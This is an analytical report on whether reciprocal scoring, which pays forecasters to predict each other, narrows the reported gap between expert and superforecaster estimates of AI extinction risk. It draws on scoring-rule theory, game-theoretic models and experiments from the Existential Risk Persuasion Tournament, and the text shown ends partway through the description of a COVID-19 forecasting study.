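# Does paying forecasters to predict each other shrink disagreement about AI extinction risk?

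## Why are forecasters paid to predict each other, and what would it mean for that to shrink disagreement?

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events and the organisers reward the most accurate forecasters. The format developed around questions whose answers are known within months, such as elections, oil prices or the spread of a disease. In recent years, the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues have tried to extend it to existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity.

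The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. The organisers recruited domain experts for their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war. Williams warns that the biorisk experts, at least, do not represent their field, because the organisers sought some experts interested in existential risk.

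The median domain expert gave a 3% chance of AI extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, as Rose Hadshar reports in an overview written with the institute. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, so one person at 90% hardly moves it. "AI extinction" here means AI killing everyone or cutting the world population below 5,000.)

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction, so for questions reaching past 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would answer. Paying people to guess the group's answer may make the published estimates closer together than the forecasters' actual beliefs. In this report, "compression" means a narrowing of the gap between published estimates caused by the method rather than by new evidence.

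### Paying for honesty when the answer will be known

The usual tool for paying forecasters is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating the probability she actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, write it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The organiser pays a fixed reward minus the score.

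Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. If she reports 30%, her penalty is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, so given her belief, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she reports 10%, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.01, and her expected penalty rises to 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she reports 50%. In general, for a belief p and a report g, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (g − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero when she reports what she believes.

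### Why the contract fails for extinction

If the same contract covered extinction by 2100, many participants would be dead before the payment date even without a catastrophe. The prize would therefore give them little reason to work hard on the question, though the long wait alone would not give them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

The dishonesty arises because one of the two outcomes leaves nobody to collect. Any payment that counts for more under one outcome than under the other stops the rule from being proper. Hoga and Lehmann study a milder version of this problem, in which forecasters prefer earlier payment to later. In their example, Alice leads a best-of-three match 1–0. She could win the series in the next game, which would get the forecaster paid early, while Bob needs two more games to win. Because the forecaster values early payment more, she does best to overstate Alice's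 chances. If each game is a coin flip, Alice's true chance is 75%, but a forecaster who values the earlier payment 10% more should report about 76%. The paper also finds strong evidence from a real tournament that forecasters respond to such incentives.

Hoga and Lehmann do not discuss extinction, but their algebra also applies to it. Let p be the forecaster's probability that the event happens, and let w be how much she values the payment if it happens, relative to if it does not. Under the Brier score, her best report is wp / (wp + 1 − p). If w = 1, this equals p. If the event would kill her, w = 0 and her best report is zero whatever p is. Someone who believes 30% and someone who believes 0.01% would both do best to report 0%. An ordinary outcome-based prize would therefore remove all disagreement from the reports, which matters when comparing it with paying forecasters to predict each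 other.

Brier scoring also gives forecasters little incentive to report small probabilities accurately. Even if a forecaster could collect after extinction, one who believed 3% and reported 0.38% would add only about 0.0007 to her expected Brier penalty, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring because it responds more strongly to differences between small probabilities, though there would still be no one left to pay after extinction.

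Organisers could instead pay for accuracy on short-run questions and trust whoever does well on them, but track records so far give no reason to prefer 3% or 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 such questions from the XPT that had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on them overall. The institute's companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

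### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into independent groups, and pay each person by how close her answer comes to the median answer of another group, called the reference group. The idea comes from John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick.

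The organisers can compute every score once both groups have submitted their answers, so forecasters get feedback in days instead of waiting until 2100. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard", where the gold standard is checking forecasts against events. They concede that two groups may converge because they share a misconception.

Paying forecasters to predict each other's answers is meant to produce useful estimates of the truth. The hope is that each forecaster expects the others to be careful and well informed, and so concludes that her own best estimate is also the best prediction of theirs. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what she thinks of the others and what she knows that they don't.

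The number of answers organisers ask for also matters a good deal. In the 2021 design, each person submitted one answer, which served both as her forecast of the event and as her guess about the other group. The XPT asked each participant for her own forecast, the probability she put on the event, and for separate peer forecasts, her predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Someone who believed 5% and expected the superforecasters to say 1% could write down both numbers. A payment based on the gap between her peer forecast and the superforecasters' median would not depend on the 5%, so her honesty about that number has to rest on something else, such as professional pride or interest in the question.

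### Three routes to a smaller gap

Paying forecasters to predict each other could bring published estimates closer together because forecasters report numbers they don't quite believe, because they change their minds, or because of how analysts weight the answers. These effects have different causes, so evidence against one is not evidence against the others.

*Shading* means reporting a number one does not believe. A forecaster may think the reference group is too relaxed about a risk but still lower her answer to match theirs. Or she may know something the others have missed and leave it out because including it would move her away from their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog column, warns that good forecasters will converge on a poor crowd's answer if they expect a poor crowd, and that they will ignore "secret knowledge". Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023),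 in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, explain that paying people directly for agreement draws out only what everyone already knows and tempts them to hedge toward the estimate they all shared before any of them had private information.

There is some evidence that people paid to predict each other misreport their beliefs. In the 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues describe a trial in which two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of COVID-19 deaths under various policies. Of the nineteen who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Those seven put the average difference at about 15%, which is small next to an eightfold disagreement, though the figure relies on their own recollection. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, describes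 a simple game in which online workers paid through a related peer-based scheme reported less truthfully than workers given no incentive, because the paid workers coordinated on untrue answers.

Predicting each other may also shrink disagreement by *changing minds*, in which case forecasters still report what they believe. To predict a group's median, a forecaster has to work out how its members think, and she may find their reasoning better than she expected and revise her own forecast. It is debatable whether this is bad. Learning that careful people disagree with you is arguably evidence in itself, and a policymaker may prefer an estimate from someone who has taken it into account. The compression would be troubling if the exercise wore people down toward the middle without giving them a reason to move. The effect is also hard to isolate in the XPT, because participants spent months in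 discussion and could earn money by persuading one another.

*Weighting* happens after the tournament and doesn't require anyone to change their answers or beliefs. An analyst scores participants on intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well their peer forecasts matched the reference groups' answers, and gives high scorers more influence over the published estimate. Hadshar presents the case that people who are good at predicting others also tend to do better on short-range questions, so their views deserve extra weight if that carries over to the long run. She also notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They could therefore have scored well by knowing their colleagues, without any special insight into AI. Since the best predictors of others in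 the XPT also gave lower risk estimates, weighting by this score lowers the published estimate.

### How far apart are 3% and 0.38%?

To say that disagreement shrank, one needs a measure of it, and the common measures can give opposite answers.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the difference in percentage points. The medians of 3% and 0.38% differ by 2.62 points, which looks small next to typical gaps in election polls. Their ratio makes the same disagreement look large, since 3% is about 7.9 times 0.38%. On a base-10 log scale, the medians are 0.9 apart, almost a full order of magnitude.

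Which risk looks most disputed also depends on the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms" and most similar on nuclear war. The table compares median estimates of extinction by 2100 from three causes. The pathogen figures are from Williams, and the experts' nuclear figure is quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's announcement.

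| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 0.90 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 | 0.87 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 | 100 | 2.00 |

By ratio, AI and nuclear war are about equally contentious and engineered pathogens are far ahead of both. (The pathogen row deserves some caution. The organisers asked that question only in surveys before and after the tournament, and just seven biorisk experts completed the later one.)

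Percentage points are useful for comparing expected losses, because a difference of 2.62 points in extinction risk across eight billion people is roughly 210 million expected deaths. Ratios come closer to measuring how far apart the two groups' beliefs are. By Bayes' rule, someone at 0.38% should move to 3% only after seeing evidence that is about eight times as likely in a world headed for AI extinction as in one that isn't.

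Measuring the gap in percentage points can be a very misleading way to detect compression. If everyone in both groups halved their estimate, the medians would become 1.5% and 0.19%. The gap in points would also halve, but the ratio between the medians would stay the same. Any procedure that lowers all the estimates by the same proportion will therefore look like growing agreement if the gap is measured only in points.

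Medians also don't show how much forecasters within a group disagree. Two groups could both have a median of 1%, with forecasts ranging from 0.8% to 1.2% in one and from 0.001% to 40% in the other. An analyst can measure this spread on a log scale by taking the logarithm of every individual forecast and computing the standard deviation, or the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst must replace forecasts of 0% with some small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

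Estimates of tiny probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants. Still, part of any spread among very low estimates may come from how people handle small numbers.

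### The case that disagreement survives

There is a reasonable argument that none of this should worry a reader of the XPT much. Karger and colleagues, in the 2022 report, present peer-based measures partly as a way to measure how far apart schools of thought are. When people state their own forecast and their peer forecasts separately, an observer can learn whether each side knows what the other thinks, which an ordinary survey would miss. If two groups predict each other correctly and keep their own numbers, they disagree despite understanding each other's views. If they predict each other badly, some of the disagreement may come from mistakes about what the other side believes.

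In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, and that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. On its face, this shows lasting disagreement and a misperception that only the peer forecasts could have revealed.

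A narrower spread of forecasts doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters disagree less. Careless answers vary widely, so if payment makes people think harder, it should remove some of that variation without changing their real disagreement. The 2022 report counts this reduction in noise as a benefit of the method.

An eightfold difference that remains after payment shows that compression was incomplete, though it doesn't rule out partial compression, because the same people might have differed twentyfold without the payment. Testing this would require knowing what they would have reported under a different rule or no rule.

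## When does payment for matching others change the number a forecaster reports?

Theory can show when a forecaster gains by reporting a number she doesn't believe and how far she should move it from her true estimate, but not what the XPT's participants would have written under another payment rule. Whether she gains, and how far she should move, depend largely on what she thinks the other forecasters know.

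### A model in which nobody shades

Karger and colleagues support reciprocal scoring with a small formal model, which they adapt from the beauty-contest game in Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (2012). An organiser wants to know some number θ, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A very large number of forecasters take part, and each goes through three steps:

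1. She chooses an amount of effort e and pays a cost C(e), which rises with effort (each extra hour costs at least as much as the last). In return she gets a private estimate θᵢ, called a signal. Signals follow a normal distribution centred on the truth with variance 1/e, so more work makes the signal more precise.
2. She submits a forecast f.
3. She receives a payoff U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e), where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts.

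The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake, and the organiser can't observe it. The organiser sets the weight π, which is the prize for being close to the others.

To find her best forecast, differentiate the expected payoff with respect to f and set the result to zero:

α(f − E[θ|θᵢ]) + π(f − E[f̄|θᵢ]) = 0

f = (α·E[θ|θᵢ] + π·E[f̄|θᵢ]) / (α + π)

So she reports a weighted average of her own estimate of the truth and the average report she expects from the others. (The paper's formula omits the division by α + π, which is harmless if the two weights add up to one.)

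Now suppose the others report their signals honestly. Those signals are spread evenly around the true value θ, so their average is θ, and guessing that average is the same as guessing θ. Her best guess of θ is her own signal, θᵢ, because the model gives every possible value of θ the same prior probability and she has no other information. Since θᵢ is her best guess of both targets, she reports it however large the prize is.

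The prize does make her work harder. Her forecast error has variance 1/e for both targets, so her expected payoff is −(α + π)/e − C(e). If each unit of effort costs a constant c, she chooses e = √((α + π)/c). Raising the prize from zero to π = α then makes her signal about 41% more precise, and she still reports honestly.

In the original game, Myatt and Wallace let players choose which sources to study, and find that the clearest sources get the attention even when they are not very accurate. Karger and colleagues' adaptation leaves out this choice and gives each forecaster an independent, unbiased signal, so forecasters can't all end up relying on the same clear but mistaken source.

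### Adding a shared starting point

The assumption that nobody knows anything beforehand matters a lot. Forecasters usually share some information about a quantity before they start, as Ottaviani and Sørensen note in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006).

Suppose everyone starts from a public estimate of 100 million pandemic deaths and considers it as informative as one person's research. If a forecaster's own research points to 500 million, her honest estimate is 300 million, halfway between the two. But she knows the others also started from 100 million, so she expects their average report to be lower than her estimate. Payment for matching them therefore gives her a reason to report less than 300 million.

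If everyone reasons this way, the weight each person puts on her own research falls from its honest value b to αb / (α + π(1 − b)). This formula comes from adding a normally distributed prior to the 2021 model and solving it again. In the example, b is one half. When π equals α, the weight drops to one third and she reports about 233 million. When π is five times α, it drops to one seventh and she reports about 157 million. If there is no shared information, b is 1 and the formula gives 1, so she reports honestly, as before.

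As the prize grows, the private research disappears from the reports, leaving only the shared figure. Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove a much more general version of this in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. They study games in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. In one game, players label images and score when their labels match. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because she doubts that her partner knows what a woodcock is.

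They show that any such game with strictly decreasing rewards has an equilibrium (a set of answers from which no player gains by changing only their own) in which everyone gives the correct answer based on common knowledge. Common knowledge is what all players know, know that the others know, and so on without end. They also show that, without a way to check answers, no payment rule can guarantee anything more informative unless the designer makes assumptions about who knows what. The result is therefore partly a defence of paying for agreement.

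The loss of information can be severe. In one of their examples, with a coloured card replacing their abstract symbols, the card is red in situation 1 (40% chance) and blue in situations 2 (35%) and 3 (25%). Amanda can tell only whether it is situation 1, and Ben can tell only whether it is situation 3. They earn a prize if they name the same colour.

- If Ben answers honestly, he says red in situations 1 and 2, because red is then slightly more likely.
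- When Amanda knows the card is blue, she thinks there is a 58% chance that it is situation 2 and Ben is about to say red. So she says red as well.
- Since Amanda now always says red, Ben should too.

They end up always answering red, although the card is blue 60% of the time. In situation 3, both know it is blue and still say red.

The same can happen when the organiser asks for the median of an uncertain quantity instead of its most likely value. But Waggoner and Chen show that when players report the quantity's average and are penalised by the square of the distance between their answers, the same back-and-forth reasoning converges on the common-knowledge answer. Reciprocal scoring is closer to this case because it uses a squared penalty, although its target is a group's median.

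### Two groups that know they disagree

So far, forecasters have differed only in their information. That doesn't fit a dispute in which both sides have read the same arguments, know each other's numbers and keep their own. Robert Aumann proved in 1976, as Aaronson states the theorem in *The Complexity of Agreement*, that honest and perfectly rational people who share a prior can't hold different opinions once those opinions are common knowledge. So people who still disagree when their opinions are common knowledge started from different priors or aren't perfectly honest and rational. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention reports from the forecasting industry that people interpret the same public data differently depending on their model.

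So take two groups with true beliefs a and b. Everyone knows both numbers and nobody changes her mind. The organiser scores each person against the other group's median. Call the groups' reports x and y. The formula for the best report gives

x = (αa + πy) / (α + π)

y = (αb + πx) / (α + π)

Multiply both lines by α + π and subtract one from the other. This gives (α + π)(x − y) = α(a − b) − π(x − y), and so

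x − y = (a − b) × α / (α + 2π)

The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by α / (α + 2π). Adding the two equations gives x + y = a + b, so the midpoint doesn't move.

When α = π, each group reports the midpoint between its own belief and the other group's report. This shrinks the gap to one third of its original size, so beliefs of 3% and 0.38% become reports of about 2.13% and 1.25%. If the midpoints are taken on a log scale, the eightfold gap becomes twofold, with reports of about 1.5% and 0.76%.

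| Prize weight π relative to α | Share of the gap that survives | Reports if the penalty is in percentage points | Ratio between reports if the penalty is on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3% and 0.38% | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 2.78% and 0.60% | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.35% and 1.04% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.13% and 1.25% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9% | 1.81% and 1.57% | 1.2 |

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and it doesn't establish how large α and π are for real forecasters. It applies only to a number that the organiser pays people to match, not to a forecaster's separate forecast of their own, so its relevance to a tournament depends heavily on which answers the tournament paid for.

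The components are standard, though. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) models people who hold a fixed internal belief and express a compromise between it and their neighbours' expressed opinions. With two people, the model gives the same fraction.

The calculation also implies, and researchers could test, that if forecasters shade their reports, the gap between the groups should shrink by a larger proportion than the spread within each group. Two members of the same group aim at the same outside target, so the difference between their reports shrinks only to α / (α + π) of its true size. With α = π, that is one half, compared with one third for the gap between the groups.

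Where the reports end up depends on whom the organiser pays each forecaster to match. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) uses the same kind of squared penalties and allows people to have openly different priors. When everyone has the same information and matching matters far more than truth, all reports approach a weighted average of the prior beliefs, with the most weight on people whom others directly or indirectly want to match. In the symmetric example above, this average is the midpoint, 1.69%. If the organiser instead scored both groups against the superforecasters' median, the superforecasters could honestly report 0.38%, while the experts would come down to 1.69% with α = π and approach 0.38% as the prize grew.

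Forecasters shade their reports less when they overestimate how much the other side agrees with them. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that people paid for exact agreement still have an incentive to report truthfully, even with different priors, if each person thinks her own answer is the one a peer is most likely to give. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* similarly lists an exception for people who wrongly assume that most others share their view, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect or projection. In the two-group example with α = π, 60% of the gap survives instead of 33% if everyone expects the other group's report to lie halfway between her own belief and what that group will really report. In a tournament built around discussion, the incentive to shade therefore gets stronger as each side learns what the other thinks.

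### When only matching counts

The two-group formula requires α to be above zero. Golub and Morris show that any positive weight on the truth leaves exactly one equilibrium in their game. If the weight is zero, any number is an equilibrium as long as everyone chooses it.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who predict pandemic deaths over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Everyone answering 0 is an equilibrium, because anyone who does the modelling and answers 500 million instead loses the prize. Everyone answering 100 million is also an equilibrium, as is everyone answering 500 million.

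They solve this by supposing that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know the group contains at least one such person. They also suppose that the prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and that anyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, so 500 million is the only equilibrium.

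That last assumption rules out the case that matters for AI risk. Suppose Anna's modelling gives 500 million, Bob's equally careful modelling gives 50 million, and Bob knows what Anna will write. Bob then earns the most by writing 500 million. The group can converge on a number because Anna reported hers honestly, but Bob's own result is never recorded.

Where honest reporting is an equilibrium, forecasters may also have easier equilibria to choose from. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) covers yes-or-no questions, where paying for agreement supports honesty if, whichever answer a player would honestly give, a peer is more likely to give the same answer than the opposite one. Even then, players earn the maximum payment if they all agree to say "yes" regardless of what they believe. Waggoner and Chen show that equilibria that reveal nothing are close to unavoidable for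 any rule that can't check answers, so this problem isn't specific to reciprocal scoring.

### Four replies to the worry about gaming

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways forecasters might depart from honest, careful answers and offer a remedy for each. Some of these remedies work better than others when the groups disagree about how to interpret shared evidence.

Karger and colleagues reply that shading a forecast toward a group one thinks is biased stops being the best strategy when everyone knows that the group's members have strong track records. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a related case in which this reply holds. If people think the group's combined answer is a better guide to the truth than their own belief, reporting honestly is their best strategy as long as the others are honest.

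An AI researcher who puts the risk at 3% can admire the superforecasters' record on elections and oil prices and still believe that they underrate AI. Their record doesn't change where she expects their median to be, and that expectation is enough to make her shade her forecast toward it. The reply therefore depends on trust about this particular question, which is missing when the groups disagree.

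A forecaster who is paid to match another team may leave an untranslated article she has found out of her forecast because she expects that the other team hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should assume that the team has it.

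The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each person has a 1% chance of finding the article, the whole team misses it about 60% of the time. If each has a 10% chance but the team has only twelve people, the size of each team that Karger and colleagues recruited for their COVID-19 study, the team misses it 28% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others', which is doubtful. If nobody on the team reads the article's language, adding more people who can't read it either won't help.

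Even so, this is a decent answer to worries about missing facts. It helps little when both teams have the article and one is unconvinced by it. The information has to persuade roughly half a team to move its median, and the 0.5% figure concerns only whether a single person finds the article.

To counter laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring visible contributions to team discussion, and running a contest within each team for the best written rationales, with outside judges. These measures still work fairly well when forecasters disagree, because none of them rewards a forecaster for the number she reports. Judges can give high marks to careful arguments for both 3% and 0.38%. But the measures encourage effort without encouraging honesty about the final number, so a forecaster can write an excellent rationale and still nudge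 her estimate toward the other team's median.

Friends on opposite teams could collude by agreeing on an answer and skipping the analysis. Anonymous teams would make this harder, as would monitoring people's reasoning and scoring each person against several other teams or randomly chosen members of them. Disagreement about AI doesn't weaken these safeguards. However, anonymity won't stop forecasters from coordinating around a well-known estimate, because each can guess, without speaking to the others, that they will stay near it.

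### Prizes for the top few

Tournaments often give prizes to the best few scorers instead of paying everyone in proportion to accuracy. In their 2021 experiment, for instance, Karger and colleagues paid $100 to each of the five most accurate forecasters in a scored condition. Such prizes create a separate incentive, which in most theoretical models makes forecasts differ more.

Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a winner-take-all contest with a very large number of forecasters who share a prior and also have private information. The organiser scores them against the actual outcome. If a forecaster moves her report slightly from her honest forecast, away from the shared prior, she barely lowers her chance of being exactly right, but she would share the prize with fewer people because fewer rivals report numbers that far from the prior. Everyone therefore puts too much weight on private information.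 In the pandemic example, where the honest report was 300 million and payment for matching with π = α lowered it to 233 million, this contest would raise it to about 347 million.

If forecasters have no shared prior, the distortion disappears and everyone reports honestly. The 2021 model of reciprocal scoring relies on the same assumption to produce honest reports. The assumption is doubtful, and without it the two models have distortions in opposite directions.

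Other work on contests mostly agrees that they encourage extreme forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites a result that forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns of overconfident forecasts when a tournament has few questions and pays only the top places. Ottaviani (2005), in *Forecasting and rank-order contests*, finds that the incentive to stand out grows as prizes concentrate at the top. A contest that only punishes the worst forecaster discourages standing out and, with enough contestants, makes forecasters extremely cautious.

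A forecaster who is far ahead of the rest is also an exception. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that she does better to hedge toward her rivals, much as a team with a big lead plays safe near the end of a match. In their example, the best forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. With 32 or more events, reporting 70% gives her a better chance of winning than staying close to 90%, as long as her rivals stay close to 50%. Adding more questions therefore doesn't eventually make honesty the best policy in this case, as people had assumed it would.

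Reputation can also pull forecasts toward the crowd. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if an audience takes forecasts at face value and uses them to judge who is well informed, a forecaster gains by moving toward the shared prior. In the pandemic example, she would report 200 million. Professional pride may therefore not keep unpaid answers honest, because wanting to look well informed can lead a forecaster to report a number other than her best estimate.

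All of these contest models score forecasts against real events. Reciprocal scoring instead scores them against the reference group's median, so a contestant trying to win a top place would presumably move her report away from where she expects her rivals' guesses about that median to cluster. Reports would then be more scattered, even while the payment for matching drew the two groups' medians together. A wide spread of answers in a tournament with rank prizes is therefore poor evidence that people reported what they believed.

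## Does peer payment distort forecasts when the answer can be checked?

On questions that resolve within weeks, researchers can pay some forecasters for matching others and some for being right, then compare their accuracy. Karger and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021 and found almost no difference between the two groups. This suggests that paying people to match others can get them to make an effort. It is weaker evidence about whether such payment compresses the range of forecasts, since forecasts can bunch together and become more accurate at the same time.

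### A randomised comparison

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 195 for failing comprehension or attention checks, rushing, or giving logically impossible answers, which left 1,284. Each person answered ten forecasting questions about 30 June, which was less than four weeks away. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the weather, oil and share prices, and the number of earthquakes.

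For each question, participants gave five numbers, from the 5th percentile (a value with a 5% chance of being above the outcome) to the 95th. The researchers assigned them at random to three arms:

- In the Brier arm, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each.
- In the reciprocal arm, the five people who came closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters won $100 each.
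- In the control arm, five people won $100 in a lottery. The instructions told everyone to answer as they would if a friend had asked for their opinion.

The main measure of error was the squared distance between a person's middle forecast and the outcome, averaged over the ten questions and rescaled so that the control arm's mean was zero. Lower is better. (The control arm's median is below zero because a few terrible forecasters pull its mean up.)

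| | Control | Brier | Reciprocal | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 433 | 423 | 428 | 17 |
| Median error, middle forecast only | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Median error, all five percentiles | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Median minutes spent | 37.1 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 134.5 |
| Median sources consulted per question | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.0 |

On the middle forecasts, the difference between the two scored arms was tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control arm. The two scored arms didn't differ significantly on any single question either. The closest to significance was the number of Americans vaccinated, where the reciprocal arm did slightly better (p = 0.06). Karger and colleagues also found no significant difference in a pilot almost a year earlier, with different people and questions, though they describe it as underpowered.

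The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two rules work equally well. If the reported standard errors of 0.05 apply roughly to the medians, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.15 in favour of Brier scoring or 0.13 in favour of reciprocal scoring. Brier scoring beat the control arm by only 0.19. So the results fit well with reciprocal scoring working as well as Brier scoring, but it could also lose a fair part of that advantage.

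The stakes were also low. Five $100 prizes among 428 people average about $1.17 per person, on top of a $5 fee. However, winners in both scored arms could also join later competitions as superforecasters. People might distort their forecasts more for a larger prize.

Participants in the two scored arms seem to have worked about equally hard, with no significant difference in time spent (p = 0.48) or sources consulted (p = 0.72). This may not hold for every kind of peer payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes another three-arm experiment, in which people could do extra work to learn which of two boxes was the right one. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of this work than people with no incentive, but less than people who bet on the truth.

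### Did the forecasts bunch together?

Analysts can't detect compression from accuracy alone. Suppose two forecasters expect 60 and 80 degrees in New York and the actual temperature is 70. If payment for matching leads them to report 65 and 75 instead, their disagreement and their errors both halve. An analyst looking only at accuracy would conclude that the payment had done no harm.

Karger and colleagues don't report how far apart people's forecasts were in each arm, which would be the most direct test, but the average errors provide indirect evidence. On any question, a group's average squared error equals the squared error of its average forecast plus the variance of its members' forecasts. If payment for matching had pulled people's forecasts tightly together without moving the group's average, the average error would have fallen. But it was slightly higher in the reciprocal arm than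 in the Brier arm (−0.12 against −0.18), and the two arms' median forecasts were similar on most questions.

Extreme bunching therefore looks unlikely. Modest bunching would be hard to detect this way, because a few wild forecasts strongly affect the averages. Only the top five won prizes, which may have given people some reason to stand out and offset a pull toward the crowd.

People paid to match the superforecasters didn't end up noticeably closer to them. The reciprocal arm's median was closer than the Brier arm's to the superforecasters' median on only three of the ten questions. On one of those three, the superforecasters expected 180 earthquakes, while the reciprocal arm's median was 133 and the Brier arm's was 130.

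The most likely explanation is that participants had little idea what the superforecasters would say. People can't shift their forecasts toward someone else's answer without some idea of what it is. If participants want to guess what an accurate panel thinks about the weather in Sydney, the sensible way is to look up the weather there, as they would for their own forecast.

The instructions encouraged this approach by describing superforecasters as very accurate and telling participants that being accurate was therefore the best way to win. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* finds that assuring people that honest answers earn more tends to make their answers more accurate, whether or not they understand the payment rule. Some of the reciprocal arm's success may therefore come from the instructions.

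The scored arms differed significantly only when the researchers scored all five percentiles, with −0.51 for the reciprocal arm and −0.61 for the Brier arm (p = 0.03). This difference may have little to do with insight, because the score adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome and so penalises any width. If a forecaster gives 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 degrees and the temperature is 75, her middle forecast is exactly right but her penalty is 500. If she had given 70, 73, 75, 77 and 80, her penalty would have been 58, even if the wider range better described what she knew.

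The two arms also received different advice about how wide to make their ranges. The Brier arm was told that a narrower range could earn a better score, but was also warned about overconfidence. The reciprocal arm was advised to match the width of the superforecasters' ranges. Based on each arm's median answers, the reciprocal arm's range between the 5th and 95th percentiles was wider on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. On the typical question, it was about 20% wider.

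The payment rule, or at least the way the researchers explained it, therefore seems to have changed what people reported. But the arm with the clearer incentive to understate its uncertainty was the one paid for accuracy. (These ranges show how unsure a typical person claimed to be, which is different from how much people disagreed with each other.)

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also points out that this experiment departs from the core idea of reciprocal scoring, in which comparable groups predict each other. Here, ordinary participants predicted the forecasts of a more skilled panel of superforecasters. The instructions said that the superforecasters were trying to match one another, but they were actually competing for prizes that depended on real outcomes. Their median was therefore tied to those outcomes, which is impossible for any reference group on a question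 about extinction.

### Two teams that agreed about COVID-19

In the second study in the 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues had skilled forecasters predict each other. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of a dozen people with strong records and gave them two weeks to estimate American deaths from COVID-19. The teams forecast total deaths in 2020 and 2021 without any new policy, then under each of eleven policies and two policy bundles. Members worked alone for four days before they could see their own team's discussion and median forecasts, and the teams had no contact with each other. The researchers set each person's bonus by reciprocal scoring.

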